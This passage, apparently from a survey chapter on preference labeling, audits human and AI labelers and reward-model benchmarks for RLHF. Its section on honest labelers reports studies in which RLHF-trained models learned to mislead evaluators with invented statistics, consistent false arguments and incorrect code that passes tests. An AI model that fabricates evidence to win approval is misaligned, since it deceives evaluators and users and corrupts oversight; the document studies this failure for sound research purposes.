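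Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 labelers. With DPO training, RGPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%, but lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's from 78.2% to 77.1%. With SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, RGPO raised Qwen's length-adjusted win rate on another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, from 73.1% to 80.1%.

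Part of RGPO's gain may come from discarding contested pairs. RGPO classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% when every labeler counted equally. Removing the pairs on which labelers reported the least confidence raised Llama's DPO result on Arena-Hard to 45.2%, an improvement about half as large as RGPO's.

A labeler's reliability score is their probability of giving the right label, averaged over the three possible true answers. Someone whose labels were unrelated to the truth would score one third, whichever labels they favored. MultiPref's labelers averaged 0.65. A few scored below 0.4, but Huang and colleagues found that this was mainly because they had labeled very few pairs, which made their scores unstable. A developer who dismissed everyone below 0.4 would therefore be removing people largely because they had labeled so few pairs.

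Difficult assignments can also lower a labeler's score. Huang and colleagues argue that the method does not unfairly penalize people who receive many ambiguous pairs, but its equations have no term for difficulty. In the two-answer version, a labeler gets half credit for either choice when a pair's answers remain equally probable. A specialist who mostly receives such pairs would see their score drift toward 50%.

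The method is less well supported on HelpSteer2, which does not include labeler identities. Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list instead, treating all the labels in third place, for example, as one person's work. The six positions had reliability scores from 0.48 to 0.70 and different scoring patterns, which the researchers interpret as useful information about label quality. But the positions may differ because of the pairs they cover, and a low score doesn't identify anyone the developer could retrain. RGPO raised the DPO-trained Llama's Arena-Hard result on this dataset from 35.0% to 36.7%, slightly below the 36.9% the model had scored before training on any of these comparisons.

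### Users as labelers

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better. Users know what they wanted from their own prompts, but they have no particular reason to choose carefully. The developer can't put gold tasks into their conversations or require them to judge the same pair twice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two responses with models of different quality, then seeing how often each user picks the better model:

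P(user picks model A) = 1/2 + η · (μ − 1/2)

Here μ is how often fully attentive users would prefer model A, and η is the user's attentiveness from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.74, a user picks A 74% of the time when fully attentive (η = 1), 62% when η = 0.5, and 50% when clicking at random (η = 0). An alternating algorithm, broadly similar to Dawid and Skene's, estimates how attentiveness varies across users and then how attentive each user is.

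Cai and Li tested the idea on simulated users, mostly 400 of them with 50 comparisons each, and used a reward model to supply the attentive choices. They kept the 80% of users who appeared most attentive and trained a model on their choices with DPO. Filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the model it started from from 58% to 64% in one setup, but only from 67% to 68% in another. When both responses came from the same model, the win rate was 59% with or without filtering, whereas filtering by the users' true attentiveness gave 67%.

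Real users may not fit the formula. Someone who prefers the weaker model's shorter answers will look inattentive however carefully they choose, and so can a user whose prompts the weaker model handles well. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account. This would help with differences between topics, but separating unusual taste from carelessness would be harder.

### Changes within one person's judgments

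A single reliability score is suitable only if a labeler judges the same way throughout their work. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes an audit for cases where a labeler's judgment changes. The hypothesis is that labelers under sustained strain, for instance after many prompts about abuse or self-harm, increasingly prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation.

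If a share f of the labels comes from people in such a state, and the state raises their chance of preferring the validating response by δ, the average preference for that response rises by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would only measure this shifted preference more precisely. A reward model that fitted it exactly would score the validating response 0.12 higher than the other. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy would then favour the validating response by an extra factor of about 3.3.

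Labelers who share a vendor, a schedule and a stream of distressing prompts may also shift together. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustration, 1,000 labelers work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, so their labels provide only as much information as those of about 48 independent people. The correlation makes the shift harder to measure but doesn't change its size. Nobody has measured this correlation, or f and δ, in preference labeling.

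Developers rarely record how labelers feel, so an auditor relies on indirect signs such as the share of recent prompts that were sensitive, the length of the session and the time between judgments, calculated from timestamps. The auditor then checks whether labelers' choices change with these signs, after accounting for the topic, the model version and any new instructions. If choices stay stable within sessions, it is less plausible that labelers' feelings are affecting them.

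There is no direct evidence yet that such shifts affect preference labels. Evidence about strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot to test whether their measures detect the predicted style in model outputs, but it could not establish that labelers' states caused that style. A developer could get more direct evidence by placing the same pairs early and late in different sessions. Factual gold tasks wouldn't be enough, because a tired or distressed person may still know which answer is correct while preferring a different tone.

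### Labelers who use AI

A labeler who hands the work to a capable chatbot could pass most of these checks, because the chatbot would answer easy gold tasks correctly, make many of the same choices when a task is repeated, and agree with other labelers who use it. The developer would be paying for human judgment but unknowingly receiving feedback from an AI model it has not tested as a labeler.

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by 404 Media in September 2026, reported that several contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do their work. One contractor said that people were let go for it "all the time". Another admitted using AI and shared what they said was their termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which had employed two of the contractors, told Cox that it prohibits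 using language models to complete projects and immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

An internal document told reviewers not to use AI detectors, because they are unreliable, and to "Judge the overall pattern, not one clue." Signs of AI use included repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. The document also told reviewers not to explain their suspicions to the worker, because doing so would make AI use easier to hide.

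Checking several clues is sensible but can still lead to false accusations. An experienced labeler may work fast and use em dashes. Cox gives no error rate for these reviews, but even a low one matters when some of the projects have more than 10,000 contractors. Suppose 5% of 10,000 contractors use AI. If reviewers catch 80% of them and wrongly suspect 3% of everyone else, they will flag 400 people who used AI and 285 who did not, so about 42% of the accusations will be false.

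Withholding the reasons makes such mistakes harder to correct, because the accused person can't offer an innocent explanation. A team could instead have the person label new pairs under supervision, and set their recent labels aside until it knows the result. Most of the clues, such as punctuation, also depend on written comments, so when a labeler only chooses between two responses, speed may be the only sign left.

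### Deliberate mislabeling

Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they tried to sabotage the training by choosing responses at random or picking the worst one, though they were unsure how much difference it made. This single anonymous account does not show how common such behaviour is.

Gold tasks would usually catch a labeler who sabotaged every item. Dawid and Skene's method could also recover information from that labeler's answers, because a labeler with 10% accuracy on two-way choices is as informative as one with 90% accuracy once the labels are reversed. Occasional sabotage is harder to detect. A labeler who is normally 90% accurate but deliberately tries to pick the worse response on 15% of items has an overall accuracy of 78%. They would pass a test that requires at least 15 correct answers out of 20 about 73% of the time.

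Developers may not notice the damage later. When Wu swapped 10% of the labels in a set of comparisons, the resulting reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. A workforce would produce about the same number of reversed choices if one labeler in ten always chose the worse response, or if one in five clicked at random. Swapping 30% of the labels nearly destroyed the reward signal when Wu targeted the closest pairs, but left it largely intact when Wu targeted the clearest ones. Gold tasks with highly certain answers mostly test labelers on clear pairs, where swapped labels did less damage in Wu's experiment.

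### Honest labelers and persuasive wrong answers

All of this assumes that a careful and honest person can tell which response is better. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers. For questions about long passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer with its supporting argument. For programming problems, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

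| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passage questions, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

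After training, the models' answers were hardly any more correct, but the evaluators approved them more often. The evaluators were still trying as hard as before. They used the full three minutes on the passage questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterward (558 seconds compared with 540), so a timing check would not have detected a problem.

Wen and colleagues also examined how the outputs misled people. The original model's arguments for wrong answers were often contradictory, while the trained model's were consistent and included more convincing invented evidence. In one case, the trained model made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Its incorrect programs were harder to read but could pass all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote.

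Adding labelers can make this worse. If each person independently has a 58.5% chance of being wrong on a question, a majority of three is wrong 63% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method would tend to give higher accuracy estimates to the people who made the common mistake.

The models were small and are now old, and evaluators with more time might have done better. The programming reward was a substitute for human judgment, though it correlated with the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as those verdicts correlated with each other. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards made errors more persuasive, and that reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably do so.

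Later research supports this. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%. In a marketplace setting, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that human evaluators tended to judge dense answers with many references as better, whether or not the references were credible or relevant.

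People can learn to resist a misleading AI if they find out when it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently accurate AI persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without this feedback, the accurate AI persuaded participants 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. Labelers are often in the same position as the group without feedback, since they may never learn whether the answer they preferred was true. However, the study's participants were not comparing responses, and the AI was instructed to persuade them.

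Developers could give labelers feedback by revealing the answers to some gold tasks. They then couldn't use those tasks to test the same labeler again, and the answers might help the labeler recognise other gold tasks. Labelers may also struggle to apply what they learn to new tasks. Jones and colleagues' participants could learn to distrust one adviser, whereas a labeler usually doesn't know which model wrote a response and has to judge from the text.

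Gold tasks also go out of date as the policy changes. In the first of Wen and colleagues' setups, evaluators accepted 41% of the original model's wrong answers but 65% of the trained model's, so a test built from early outputs would have overstated how well they could judge later ones. Developers therefore need new gold tasks built from the current policy's outputs, including its most convincing mistakes. The correct answers to these tasks have to come from experts with enough time to check the facts, or from running programs against a much fuller set of tests.

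## Checking AI labelers

Most checks for human labelers also work on AI labelers, which are much cheaper to retest. But a small fault in an AI labeler can bias a whole dataset, because one model with one prompt applies the same habits to every pair. The habits of 200 human labelers differ and partly cancel out.

### From a principle to a training label

For Constitutional AI's multiple-choice questions, Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison. They also put some worked examples in the prompt. The labeler's probabilities for the two options became a soft label. With a label of q for response A, such as 0.70, the reward model's loss becomes

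−[ q · log σ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − q) · log σ(r_B − r_A) ]

This loss is smallest when the score gap is ln(q / (1 − q)), or 0.85 for a label of 0.70. A soft label therefore sets a target for both the size and the direction of the gap.

Soft labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. But when the labeler wrote out its reasoning first, it usually stated which response was better, so the probabilities came out close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues limited the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6. This lowers a label of 0.99 to 0.6 and reduces the target gap from 4.6 to 0.4. Without the limit, the policy learned to give more extreme responses. Over-trained policies also added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most answers to harmful prompts.

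Lee and colleagues asked the AI labeler about each pair of responses twice, swapping the order, and averaged the scores. If response A scores 0.9 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, its label is 0.65.

A labeler can also work from a rubric, a list of criteria that it marks as met or not met. The score is the share of criteria met, sometimes weighted. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) reports that developers increasingly use rubrics as rewards in reinforcement learning.

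More recent labeling systems show the AI labeler how people judged similar cases. To label data for a set of reward models, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) retrieved similar pairs that people had already labeled and put them in the prompt for each new pair of responses. It then had several strong models judge the new pair, with the responses in random order, and combined their answers. After each round of labeling, it checked the results on a separate human-labeled set.

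### A human-labeled sample for each kind of task

An audit starts with people labeling a random sample of pairs from each kind of task, without seeing the AI labeler's choices. Lee and colleagues found that an AI labeler, given their best prompts, agreed with people on 78% of summary pairs, 69% of helpfulness pairs and 72% of harmlessness pairs. The summary figure covers only pairs on which the human labeler was confident, so agreement on all summary pairs was probably lower.

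Average agreement across tasks can hide low agreement on one of them. If 90% of pairs are summaries with 80% agreement and 10% are medical questions with 55%, overall agreement is 77.5%, which looks fine. When agreement is near 75%, measuring it to within 5 percentage points takes about 290 pairs per task, and measuring it to within 10 points takes about 72.

Someone should also read the examples where the AI and human labels disagree, because the human labels may be wrong. In one experiment, an AI labeler's agreement with human harmlessness labels was modest, yet evaluators rated 88% of responses from the policy trained on its labels as harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human labels.

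### The same pair in both orders

Next, the developer shows the labeler each pair of responses in both orders, and it must choose a winner each time. Suppose it picks the same response both times in 820 of 1,000 pairs. In the other 180, it picks the same position both times, even though the responses have switched places.

If the developer had asked about each pair only once, the 180 unstable pairs could have badly skewed the results. Suppose every pair compares a new policy with an old one, the new policy's response always comes first, and the labeler favours the first position. If the 820 stable verdicts split evenly, the new policy wins 410 of them plus all 180 unstable pairs, so it appears to win 59% of the time.

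Randomising the order removes this advantage but makes the 180 labels random. Averaging both orders gives labels near 0.5, which train the reward model to score the two responses equally. That is right if they are equally good, but wrong if one is better and the labeler can't detect the difference. A developer can have people judge some of the 180 pairs to find out which case is more common. If people are also split, the pairs are close to ties. If people clearly prefer one response, people should label the pairs instead. Dropping all 180 would leave the reward model with fewer training examples of pairs that are hard for the labeler.

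The 820 stable verdicts may also be wrong. A labeler that guesses independently each time will give matching verdicts on half of its guesses, so if all 180 changes came from guessing, about 180 of the 820 stable verdicts are guesses too. The direction of the changes helps distinguish guessing from position bias. Guesses would split roughly evenly between choosing the first response twice and choosing the second twice, while a split of 170 to 10 suggests a preference for one position. More seriously, a labeler, whether human or AI, that consistently follows a bad rule, such as always picking the longer response, would pass this test on all 1,000 pairs. Only a comparison with good human labels or known answers shows how many of the 820 are correct.

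Recent measurements of position bias look contradictory. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of identical responses and found almost no preference for either position, at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. Yet in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that swapping two summaries of similar length changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model and the prompt. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark about advertising in chatbot answers, eight models had an average swap error of 31%. On one dataset in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), the older GPT-4o-mini chose the same position before and after the responses were swapped in 78.7% of pairs.

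The results probably differ mainly because the tests did. Soumik's models could declare a tie, which is the obvious answer for identical texts, while Zarei and colleagues forced a choice between different texts of similar quality. Soumik's score also subtracts choices of the second response from choices of the first, so unstable choices in both directions can cancel out. A good result on identical responses is therefore weak evidence of how a model will judge close pairs, which are common when both responses come from the same policy.

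Zarei and colleagues also found that most models favoured whichever summary was next to the article in the prompt. When the article came after the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured the second position by 3.6 to 1, and when the article came first, it favoured the first position by 52 to 1. Letting the models answer "equal" and having them assess each criterion separately reduced disagreement between orders by 44% to 65%.

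### Changes of length and format

To test whether an AI labeler prefers longer responses, a developer can lengthen a response without improving it and ask the labeler to compare the two versions. *BabelJudge* (2026) repeats some of a response's sentences, so the longer version is worse. It also tests other edits that a good labeler should notice, such as cutting sentences or changing numbers.

Soumik compared short answers with expanded versions about 2.8 times as long, and plain prose with the same content in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold text). Each score below is the share of pairs on which the model chose the longer or formatted version, minus the share on which it chose the other.

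| AI labeler | Preference for longer version | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it may be legitimate. Soumik therefore had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown in 57% of them on average, while every model except GPT-4o chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. The sample is small, but the gap for the most biased models is large enough to take seriously.

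Length is harder to separate from quality in ordinary data. In the study by Zarei and colleagues, the longer of two summaries won 74% of decided pairs, although winners were only about 13 words longer than losers on average. When the researchers held every summary to about 10% of its article's length, the longer one won 57%. A longer summary can cover more of the article, so the 74% figure isn't a pure measure of bias. Padded copies avoid this problem because they add length without adding content.

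### Responses from the labeler's own family

An AI labeler may favour responses from itself or from related models. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tests for self-preference by comparing how a model ranks its own medical answer with how other models rank the same answer. Counting how often a model picks its own answer would not be a fair test, because that answer may be better. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the others did, even a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias.

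Pombal and colleagues measured whether AI labelers favor their own responses, using tasks that a program can check. For each criterion that a response failed, they recorded whether the labeler wrongly marked it as met. In programming, 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct, but it still made this mistake about 20 times as often on its own code as on code from unrelated models, so high accuracy doesn't rule out self-preference. The effect was much weaker on instruction following, where 11 of 12 models favored their own responses but only two did so by a statistically clear margin. Direct comparisons produced more self-preference than rubrics on that task. On a medical benchmark with subjective criteria, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points.

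Other tests did not find that models consistently favour their own responses. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), 8 of 20 models favoured their own responses, 9 favoured other models' responses, and 3 were close to neutral. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark graded by three models, found no strong pattern either. A developer therefore has to test each labeler on the task it will be used for, preferably on examples with known answers.

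Self-preference is most likely to distort training data when the two responses in a pair come from different sources, such as one from the labeler's own model family and one from a person or a rival model. If both come from the policy, neither has an advantage based on model family, but the labeler may still favour the one that sounds more like its own writing.

### Repeated runs and retests

The developer should also run the same prompt in the same order several times. If 60 of 1,000 verdicts change without a swap, some of the 180 changes in the order test were probably random. Zarei and colleagues note that two of their labelers could give different verdicts on identical prompts even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make outputs most repeatable.

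Averaging repeated runs won't necessarily improve the labels. When Lee and colleagues sampled 16 lines of reasoning per pair and averaged the results, agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on the temperature. They suggest the sampled reasoning was worse.

An AI labeler needs a new audit after every change of model or prompt, even one that looks like an improvement. When Lee and colleagues added eight worked examples to a detailed prompt, agreement on summaries dropped from 77.4% to 69.8%. Even a reordered rubric needs retesting, because *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of score options and criteria affects the grades.

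Small differences between labelers may affect the trained policy. Lee and colleagues trained two policies on labels from different prompts, one with 76.1% agreement and one with 78.0%. People preferred the second policy's summaries 59% of the time. This result comes from only one pair of policies, and the reward model behind the preferred policy was less accurate on held-out human comparisons (74.2% against 77.9%).

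Retesting a new labeler takes fairly little work, because it can judge the pairs that people have already labeled. Checking a labeler on a new policy's responses takes more work, since people have to label some of them.

### Panels with shared errors

Developers often combine several AI labelers in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. On 1,000 items, the models had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 people and calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

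n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel was equivalent to only 2.18 independent votes. As k grows, this number approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6, so adding more models of the same kind would hardly help.

The panel of nine models was 72.0% accurate, while its best member scored 71.8%. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent models would almost never all be wrong together. Models from different companies were correlated nearly as strongly as models from the same company, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dawid and Skene's method was 70.7% accurate, slightly worse than a majority vote.

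Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable answers to ambiguous items. But Kohli found the same problem on RewardBench, a set of comparisons with fixed correct answers. The panel was worth 1.99 votes there and scored 92.7%, while its best member scored 95.5%.

Panels can still be useful when a developer has no human labels to show which model is best, because they protect against choosing the worst. A panel also dilutes biases that only one model has. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of five model families reduced self-preference on instruction following but didn't eliminate it. A panel wouldn't remove a preference for markdown, because most of the models share it.

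### Correcting an average with human labels

A small human sample can correct an estimate based on many AI labels. The standard method, prediction-powered inference, subtracts the AI labeler's average error on the human sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives it as

corrected rate = AI rate on n pairs − average of (AI label − human label) on m pairs

Suppose an AI labeler picks the winner between a new policy and an old one in 10,000 pairs, and the new policy wins 62%. People and the AI labeler also judge a separate random sample of 400 pairs. In 60 of these pairs, only the AI labeler favours the new policy, and in 32, only people do. The AI labeler therefore overstates the new policy's win rate in this sample by (60 − 32) / 400 = 7 percentage points, so the corrected win rate is 62% − 7 points = 55%.

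The 95% margin of error is about 4.7 points, though, and the 400 human labels alone would give 4.9. The 10,000 AI labels barely reduced the margin because the labeler disagreed with people on 23% of pairs. If it had disagreed on only 10%, with the same average error, the margin would be 3.2 points. A refinement called PPI++ gives less weight to AI labels when they are less informative, and would reduce the margin at 23% disagreement to about 4.2 points.

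The human sample has to be random. If people label only the pairs that are difficult for the AI labeler, its error on those pairs will be a poor guide to its error elsewhere. The human labels also need to be good, because the measured error won't include cases where a false claim fools both people and the AI labeler. Even a valid correction applies only to the average. It doesn't identify which of the 10,000 labels are wrong, so a reward model trained on them will still learn the labeler's biases.

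A correction measured on one model's responses may also fail on another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade biology answers from two models. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that assumed the same grading errors for both models put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. The grader could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, but did better with Qwen's. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

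The same problem can arise during training. A correction goes out of date as the policy changes, just as gold tasks do, so developers need new human labels on a sample of the current policy's outputs.

### Dividing the work

The simplest way to divide labeling between humans and AI is by criterion. Constitutional AI, for example, used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness. This makes sense if an audit shows that the AI labeler is good at one kind of judgment and poor at another.

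Another option is to send uncertain pairs to people, such as pairs whose label changes when the order is swapped or pairs on which a panel of AI labelers disagrees. In *CropReward* (2026), a project on cropping photographs, five AI models voted on each of 106,995 pairs. Their level of agreement determined how many people judged the pair, and people gave every final label.

Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a label cost $0.67 from a person and $0.06 from an AI labeler that judged each pair of responses in both orders. Suppose the AI labeler's choice changes with the order for 18% of 100,000 pairs. On those pairs, suppose people are right 70% of the time and the AI labeler 50%, and on the rest, both are right 85% of the time.

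| Who labels the pairs | Cost | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| People label everything | $67,000 | 82% |
| AI labels everything | $6,000 | 79% |
| AI labels everything, then people relabel the 18% that change | $18,000 | 82% |

The mixed approach matches human quality at about a quarter of the cost, but only because the AI labeler is as good as people on stable pairs. If the labeler were right on 75% of them, the mixed approach's accuracy would fall to 74%, and the order test would not detect the drop. People should therefore also label a random sample of the stable pairs. A 2% sample would cost about $1,100.

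AI labels have since become much cheaper. Soumik's best configuration had Gemini 2.5 Flash follow a rubric, write out its reasoning and judge each pair in both orders. It cost about $0.001 per pair and agreed with people 71% of the time, counting ties. Human labels now make up nearly all the cost of a mixed approach, so the total depends mainly on how many pairs people label.

In Kohli's results, the nine models disagreed on 681 of 1,000 items, which contained about 251 of the panel's 280 errors. Sending those items to people would let them review 90% of the errors, but they would have to label 68% of the data. The remaining 29 errors were in items on which all the models agreed.

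High-stakes pairs need a separate rule because an AI labeler can be consistently wrong, for example about a drug dose. Lee and colleagues recommend treating trained human experts as the gold standard in fields such as medicine and law. Zarei and colleagues cite research in which AI judges agreed with specialists only about two thirds of the time on tasks requiring expert knowledge.

It is less clear how much a mixed approach improves the final policy. When Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both human and AI labels for summaries, the resulting policy beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Both sets of labels covered the same dataset, so the experiment didn't test sending some pairs to people and others to AI. A method called HyPER divides pairs between people and AI by predicting which mixture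 of labels will produce the best reward model. Its experiments covered reward models and choosing the best of several responses, but *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) points out that they left open whether the benefit carries over to training a policy with DPO or reinforcement learning.

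## Testing a reward model before training against it

After training a reward model on comparisons, a developer has to decide whether it is good enough to train a policy against. The usual test is held-out accuracy, which is how often the model scores the preferred response higher in comparisons kept out of training. These comparisons should use different prompts from the training data. If 30 of the 36 comparisons from one InstructGPT ranking went into training, the other six would mostly test whether the model remembered that ranking.

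Public test sets can leak into training data. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the developers of the Skywork reward models found 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with prompts from RewardBench, then the most widely used benchmark, and removed them for the next version.

### The ceiling on held-out accuracy

Test labels contain mistakes too, which limits the score that even a perfect reward model can reach. Let a be how often the reward model picks the response that is really better, and e the share of test labels that are wrong at random. Then

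measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The first term covers pairs where the reward model and the label are both right, and the second covers pairs where both are wrong and therefore agree. With e = 0.15, a perfect reward model scores 85%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 78%.

A developer who knows e can work backwards:

a = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

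A measured 78% is corrected to 0.63 / 0.70, or 90%. The correction also widens the 95% margin of error, which on 1,000 pairs increases from 2.6 to 3.7 percentage points.

Agreement between labelers gives a rough estimate of e. Under the assumptions used earlier for human labels, 75% agreement means that each labeler is wrong about 15% of the time. Wu gives 63% agreement for Anthropic's public comparisons, which implies that about a quarter of individual labels are wrong. A reward model that scored 72% on those labels would actually be right about 93% of the time.

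All of this assumes that the labeling errors are random. Suppose the wrong 15% are all cases where labelers preferred a longer but worse response. A reward model that has learned the labelers' habits perfectly scores 100% but is right on only 85% of pairs, while one that always picks the better response scores 85%. Choosing by held-out accuracy would select the worse model, so a score above the estimated ceiling is a reason to look for a shared bias or leaked test data. The most direct way to find out is to have experts rejudge a few hundred test pairs.

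### What the benchmarks measure

Public benchmarks avoid some of this noise by using responses already checked for quality. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real chatbot users. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one acceptable response above three others, so random guessing scores 25%.

The prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions ("Answer without the letter u"), mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties, which are questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow". On a tie question, the reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the correct ones. If it scored "green" well above the other colours, the policy would learn to say "green" every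 time.

The overall score is a plain average of the six parts, although they differ greatly in size. The precise-instructions part has only 160 prompts. The best reward model that Malik and colleagues tested scored 66.3% on it, with a margin of error of about 7 points, so small differences between models on this part mean little.

Newer benchmarks test narrower abilities. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists benchmarks for long documents and for individual users' criteria, among others. In the table below, the RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench scores come from *Skill-RM* (2026), the RM-Bench score from *Patterning in Practice* (2026), and the PPE score from *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026). *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced PPE. The last row comes from *IdeaReward* (2026).

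| Benchmark | What the reward model has to do | Random guessing | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Pick the acceptable response out of four | 25% on most parts | 85.0% |
| RM-Bench | Prefer the correct response, whatever its style | 50% | 96.0% |
| JudgeBench | Pick the correct one of two answers | 50% | 85.2% |
| PPE, human preferences | Predict which response a person preferred | 50% | 69.8% |
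| IdeaRewardBench | Pick the better research idea, judged against reviews | 50% | 62.8% (best of 23 existing evaluators) |

The system that scored 85.0% gives a general-purpose model, Qwen3.5-27B, instructions and tools for judging. The same model scored 81.1% without them. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a conventional reward model less than a third of its size, scored 84.1%.

That conventional model did badly on IF-RewardBench, which tests how well a reward model can rank several responses by how closely they follow instructions. Its rankings had a correlation of only 0.133 with the correct ones, against 0.524 for the Skill-RM system. Even when a reward model has a high overall score, developers should still test it on the specific skill they plan to train.

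Scores reported for the same benchmark may also come from different tests. Lai and colleagues split each RewardBench 2 item into three pairs and left out the ties, and most of the models they tested scored around 90%. If its errors were independent, a reward model that ranks each pair correctly 90% of the time would pick the right response out of four only 73% of the time.

### Whether benchmarks predict the trained policy

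In the first of two tests, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses that one fixed model had written to each prompt. A reward model's RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses it chose.

Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning with PPO, a standard algorithm, and found the benchmark much less informative. Very low scores did predict worse policies, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% produced about equally good policies, provided they suited the training setup. If a reward model was built from a different line of models than the policy, or had learned from different kinds of prompts, the policy did much worse, even when the reward model had one of the highest benchmark scores. The researchers recommend applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's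 own base model and data.

The two tests probably differ because choosing among 16 responses only requires the reward model to judge text that the fixed model already writes, whereas reinforcement learning changes what the policy writes.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that, among the top reward models of 2024, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that scores on that benchmark tracked reward-model quality overall, but that a higher score did not always lead to a better policy. Its 7B reward model pushed the policy towards longer and longer responses, while response lengths stayed much more stable with a 72B model.

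Reward models with similar benchmark scores can produce very different results in training. Lai and colleagues compared Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, two models that write out their reasons before choosing a response, and found that they scored within a percentage point of each other on three benchmarks. They then used each as the reward for training the same 8B policy. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

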